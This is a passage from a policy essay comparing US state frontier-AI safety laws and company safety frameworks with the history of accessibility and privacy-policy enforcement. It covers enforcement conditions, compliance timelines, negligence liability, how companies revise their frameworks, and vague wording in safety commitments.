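Supporters of a federal override say that a company can't reasonably build a different model for each state, and that a few large states shouldn't set policy for the whole country. Many also worry that state rules will slow American companies in competing with China. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the three laws as part of an emerging patchwork. A developer that discovers an incident already has 72 hours to report it in two states and 15 days in the third, with different forms, offices and fees.

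The argument that state laws create a patchwork of conflicting requirements is weak for these three laws. Their definitions and framework duties are nearly identical, and a company that reports to all three states within 72 hours will meet every deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have together created a national compliance standard in practice. The patchwork argument would be stronger if other states required different tests or safeguards, since a model that satisfied one state's law could then be unlawful in another state.

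The states have also left room for federal rules. California and New York can let companies meet their incident reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal requirement. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal system in place of its whole law, but only if that system also requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. A federal law on those terms would spare companies duplicate paperwork and keep their frameworks enforceable. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers could again break their own frameworks without a penalty, unless the broken promise also misled customers or investors.

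## How far the accessibility record predicts the future of AI commitments

California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier AI safety frameworks within three years of the first company publishing one. Accessibility standards usually took far longer to gain legal force, and sometimes lost it again. No published study appears to have compared the two histories in full, so the conditions and entries in the table below are judgements based on the cases already described. The nearest precedent is *Safe on Paper*, an essay by pawn002, a developer whose colour-contrast tool spread through US federal agencies. The essay discusses how standards go out of date, not how they become binding.

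### Six conditions for enforcement

| Condition | United States | European Union | India | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to attach the standard to | Yes, the ADA since 1990 | None across the EU until 2016 | Yes, since 2017 | Mostly general law, such as negligence, until 2025 |
| A testable standard | WCAG | EN 301 549 | IS 17802 | Few agreed tests |
| An independent author | Mostly; companies belong to W3C | Mostly | Yes | No for company frameworks, yes for the EU code |
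| Identifiable injured people who can sue | Yes | Depends on the country | Yes, but slowly | Rarely before serious harm |
| A feasible repair | Usually | Usually | Usually | For some risks |
| Someone paid to enforce | Plaintiffs' lawyers | National authorities | Commissioners, with many posts empty | State attorneys general and the EU's AI Office |

Four cases can't show which of these conditions are essential, but two of them suggest that enforcement depends heavily on whether somebody gets paid to do it. From 2017 to 2024, India had a legal duty, a written standard and an independent author, but hardly anyone enforced the rules. American businesses had no binding web standard, yet they faced thousands of lawsuits because lawyers could earn fees by suing. Frontier AI now has public enforcers but no equivalent of these plaintiffs' lawyers.

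### Two years or twenty-eight

The next table shows the time from an early, widely known guideline to the date when someone first had to comply with a binding rule.

| Who had to comply | Starting point | First compliance date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | WCAG 1.0, May 1999 | June 2001 | 2 years |
| US state and local governments | WCAG 1.0 | April 2027 | 28 years, if the date holds |
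| US private businesses in general | WCAG 1.0 | None | More than 27 years so far |
| EU public bodies | WCAG 1.0 | September 2019 | 20 years |
| EU online shops | WCAG 1.0 | June 2025 | 26 years |
| Indian service providers | Government guidelines, 2009 | June 2019, under a rule later held invalid | 10 years |
| AI developers in the EU | White House commitments, July 2023 | August 2025 | 2 years |
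| AI developers in California | White House commitments | January 2026 | 2.5 years |

The interval between voluntary text and binding law was shorter for AI than for most of the accessibility cases, though it was just as short for US federal agencies. Congress ordered binding accessibility standards for those agencies in 1998, before W3C finished its guidelines, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. Because lawmaking began before the voluntary text appeared in both cases, these intervals are weak evidence of how quickly a voluntary text becomes binding.

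How long California took to make AI commitments binding also depends on the starting date. It took more than six and a half years if we count from May 2019, when governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted voluntary AI principles.

The most important difference from accessibility law is that SB 53 makes a developer follow a framework it wrote itself. A comparable accessibility law would have required each shop to write its own definition of an accessible checkout and follow it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". That is a little harsh, since a developer can be fined for ignoring its framework. But if commitments count as binding only once a law requires a particular safety test with a particular passing result, frontier AI commitments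 are not yet binding.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a similarly strict rule for choosing instruments to study. It leaves out voluntary codes unless following them creates a formal presumption of conformity with a legal duty already in force. Company frameworks would not qualify on their own.

### Why the comparison is worth making

Published standards can affect lawsuits even when no statute mentions them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal weight through negligence law, under which someone who carelessly harms another person has to pay damages. American courts often look at industry customs and standards to decide what a careful company would have done, but they can also decide that the whole industry was careless. In a 1932 case, a court found that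 a tugboat without a working radio fell below the required standard of care. Going without one was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

The same comparison could apply to an AI developer that skips an outside laboratory's test because the three-week wait would cost it $11.5 million. Suppose someone then uses the model to cause $1 billion of damage. The wait was worth its cost if:

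fall in the probability of harm × $1 billion > $11.5 million

That is true if the test would have cut the probability by more than 1.15 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a figure reliably, so the frameworks would matter in court. If the developer and three of its rivals had all promised this kind of test, the victims could argue that the industry considered it worth doing. They would still have to prove that skipping it caused the damage.

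For frontier frameworks, this is a prediction, and the accessibility record supports a modest version of it. In the Domino's case, the judges treated WCAG as a possible remedy, while liability came from the ADA. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes a similar claim about the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which is voluntary but has become a common reference point.

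A company's own reports can also become evidence against it, as Carrefour's 71 per cent audit did. If a developer reports that a safeguard is weaker than planned and hackers later exploit the weakness, the victims will easily be able to prove that the developer knew about it.

That gives developers a reason to be less candid, and a voluntary promise can have the same effect. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the current policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

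Legislators could reverse this incentive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers who join a system of private oversight from negligence claims over users' misuse of their models. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, which resembles the EU's presumption of conformity. If the private overseers were lenient, the public would give up some of its legal protection and get little in return.

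### Promises that their authors can rewrite

AI companies can amend their own safety frameworks, whereas a shop facing a court hearing over accessibility could not amend WCAG. Rost calls the AI arrangement self-referential because the developers write the standards, run the tests and decide what the results mean.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks were not simply shrinking. When these additions are counted, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of all changes.

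Zhu then checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. For 64 per cent of the changes, the account failed to identify the commitment, the direction of the change, or both. This was more common for weakenings (70 per cent) than for strengthenings (52 per cent). Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Agreement between the models was also lower on what a company had announced than on whether a commitment had become weaker.

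Karnofsky argues that a revision can be an improvement, because a promise made two years in advance may turn out to waste effort that would reduce more risk elsewhere. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that a company may simplify its public document while strengthening what it does internally. Both points are fair, and if early promises were too strict, companies would naturally weaken more of them than they strengthened. But neither point explains why companies describe the weakenings less fully than the strengthenings.

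The best reply to this objection is that lawmakers can limit developers' freedom to rewrite their commitments. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. That would make it harder to weaken commitments quietly, though developers could still do so openly. The EU's approach is a stronger answer, because independent experts drafted its code and developers can't edit the AI Act.

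### Harm that comes before a lawsuit

A blind customer who can't order a pizza today can order one after the company fixes its website, but if a model helps someone kill thousands of people, no court order can repair the damage, and the developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims. Kierans and colleagues describe how the United States dealt with this problem for nuclear power. Since 1957, a federal law has capped the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can buy. Victims should get paid quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the size of the disaster.

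But AI regulators don't have to wait for a disaster. California can fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework even if nobody gets hurt, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. Smaller incidents, such as the hacking incidents of 2026, also give authorities something to investigate. A company hacked by an AI agent can identify itself as a victim, add up its losses and sue, much as a blind customer can.

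The reply works for ordinary harms. For catastrophic ones, it relies on public officials acting early, whereas private plaintiffs brought most American accessibility cases after something had gone wrong. California nearly added private pressure in 2024. Its legislators passed SB 1047, which according to Lawfare would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms and required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

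### Tests that experts still dispute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, and that no standardised external audits exist. Rost points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, did not clearly establish whether the model had a dangerous capability.

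A law can work with an imperfect test if people agree on how to apply it, as with WCAG's contrast test. According to pawn002, the WCAG formula passes some colour combinations that people with low vision can't read, partly because it takes too little account of text size and weight. A newer method called APCA models human sight better, but a team that relied on it could break the current rules. Courts and agencies have used the older formula despite its flaws because everyone who applies it gets the same answer.

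AI laws can start with facts that are easy to check, such as whether an outside laboratory tested the model before its release. Such a check shows whether the developer followed its procedure, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe. Setting a safety threshold badly could also do more harm in AI than in accessibility, because it could clear a model that helps with weapons, whereas a bad contrast threshold leaves some text hard to read. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses the lack of agreed standards to defend a law based on disclosure. The lack of standards is a good reason not to fix thresholds yet, but a weak reason to let developers decide whether to test at all.

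Lawmakers who do adopt specific tests should plan to replace them. pawn002 recommends expiry dates and a named process for retiring a test when better evidence appears. Without such a plan, an outdated test can remain in law, as the 2008 version of WCAG has in the American purchasing rules.

### A handful of companies

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's main duties cover about five to eight companies. Accessibility law firms can spread their costs over hundreds of nearly identical complaints, but that business model could not work with only eight defendants. With so few companies covered, there will also be few rulings and settlements for other companies to learn from.

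On the other hand, eight companies are much easier to supervise than millions of websites. If an official needed four weeks to study one developer's framework, test results and incident reports, she could cover all eight in 32 weeks. No regulator could inspect every online shop that thoroughly. The small number of companies therefore hinders mass litigation but makes regulators more likely to be the enforcers, provided they can hire people who understand the tests and can withstand pressure from a few very rich companies.

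### Competition and national security

Accessibility rules don't raise national security fears, but many officials worry that strict AI rules would help a rival country, and AI companies worry about their competitors. Even Anthropic's old promise to pause had an exception in a footnote. GovAI reports that the exception first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly, and that the second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

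Competition affects laws as well as voluntary commitments. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require what developers already do. He hopes companies will adopt more cheap and useful safeguards that legislators can then make compulsory. But if competition leads companies to do less, legislators could have fewer safety practices to copy.

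Security fears can also lead to more control. According to BBB National Programs, concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models led the US government to take export control action on 12 June 2026. The government did not need a new AI safety law for this. But three days later, Politico reported that officials might modify the measure. At about the same time, a White House executive order set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their models.

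National security concerns will probably lead to AI controls that arrive and change quickly, with little role for the public. The accessibility record is almost no guide to such controls. Even when the US Justice Department delayed its web rule because of cost, it had to publish its reasons, and disabled people could challenge them in court.

### Privacy policies as a closer match

Online privacy policies are a better precedent for a company's promises about itself. The FTC has enforced them as promises to consumers since the late 1990s. If a shop promises not to sell its customers' addresses and then sells them, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception, even if no law required the promise.

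In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye applied this reasoning to the White House commitments in 2023. The firm pointed out that the FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary agreements on transferring Europeans' data. The agency also looks at the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, so a cautious phrase in the small print may not protect a company that makes a misleading claim. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the FTC telling AI companies to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

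Privacy policies resemble AI frameworks more closely than WCAG does, because the company writes the text and can revise it, and a public agency does much of the enforcement. Hartzog notes in Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2013) that nearly all the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements. A company that breaks its own promise can therefore end up with duties it can't revise. The settlement terms that Hartzog and Daniel Solove list include comprehensive compliance programmes, assessments by independent professionals and notice of changes that affect compliance. They argue that companies study these settlements so closely that they work much like a body of court decisions.

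Geoffrey Manne, who heads the research centre ICLE, doubts that the FTC's similar settlements on data security amount to a "common law". He has a point, because a judge deciding a contested case has to test both sides' arguments, while parties can settle without having theirs tested.

The FTC's current investigation fits the privacy pattern. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) quotes an Axios source as saying that the agency's subpoenas to the two companies also covered marketing materials. The agency may be comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

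The privacy model has a serious gap, however. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that deception means a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may never read the developer's policy on biological weapons, and the people most at risk from such a weapon may not be customers. The FTC also can't use deception law to require a promise from a company that hasn't made one.

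Privacy policies are therefore the better guide to what happens when an American developer breaks a commitment. The accessibility record is more useful for predicting what happens once a law names an outside standard, which the EU is closer to doing for AI.

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

SB 53 gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less, and vague wording is one way to do it. Suppose a developer is choosing between three sentences for its framework:

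- "An outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release."
- "We expect to use outside laboratories where appropriate."
- "We take biological risks seriously."

One missing test would disprove the first sentence. To prove a breach of the second, California's attorney general would have to show that a test was appropriate. The third contains almost nothing the attorney general could enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that SB 53 would let a company say it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

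Privacy policies are vague. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) found that an old and an updated Facebook policy both described close to 45 per cent of their data flows in indefinite terms such as "may" or "might". Many users believe that companies are vague on purpose, according to *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

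The evidence that enforcement caused the vagueness is much weaker. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) cites a study in which 24 policies from nine American healthcare websites became more descriptive but less clear after a federal health privacy law. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) finds that policies became harder to read between 1996 and 2021, particularly around the time of new regulations. But a policy can be hard to read because it is long and precise rather than vague.

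*Fighting the Fog* (2021) found that privacy policies remained vague and ambiguous under California's 2018 privacy law, partly because some of the law's requirements were unspecific and the state had taken limited enforcement action. This suggests that weak rules allow vague policies, rather than that strict enforcement causes them.

AI frameworks had begun to lose detail before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI progress compared with 2020–2024 rates. A later version dropped the "2x" and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In Zhu's data, 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments before January 2026 weakened them, compared with 72 per cent afterwards. There is no sign here that the new penalties weakened promises, but the sample is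 small and companies knew the law was coming. Competition and experience probably explain much of the earlier weakening.

Liability may have more effect on where companies put their promises. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it moved its security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document. Zhu found that the company never mentioned the connection in its account of the revision. Anyone who read only the new policy and the announcement could have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the commitments.

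Regulators can encourage clearer wording. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their models' answers in ways consumers wouldn't expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that companies may be able to reduce their liability with prominent disclosures, but not with fine print. If the FTC took the same approach to safety claims, a developer could promise to have every new model tested "except minor updates" and display the exception beside the promise. This would carry less legal risk for the company than an absolute promise and be more useful to the public than a vague qualifier such as "where appropriate".

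A legislature could go further and require each framework to state which test the developer will use for each dangerous capability, who will run it, and what result will trigger which safeguards. A vague answer would then itself break the law. Companies that must meet WCAG already face something similar, because they can't lower the required contrast ratio by rewording it.
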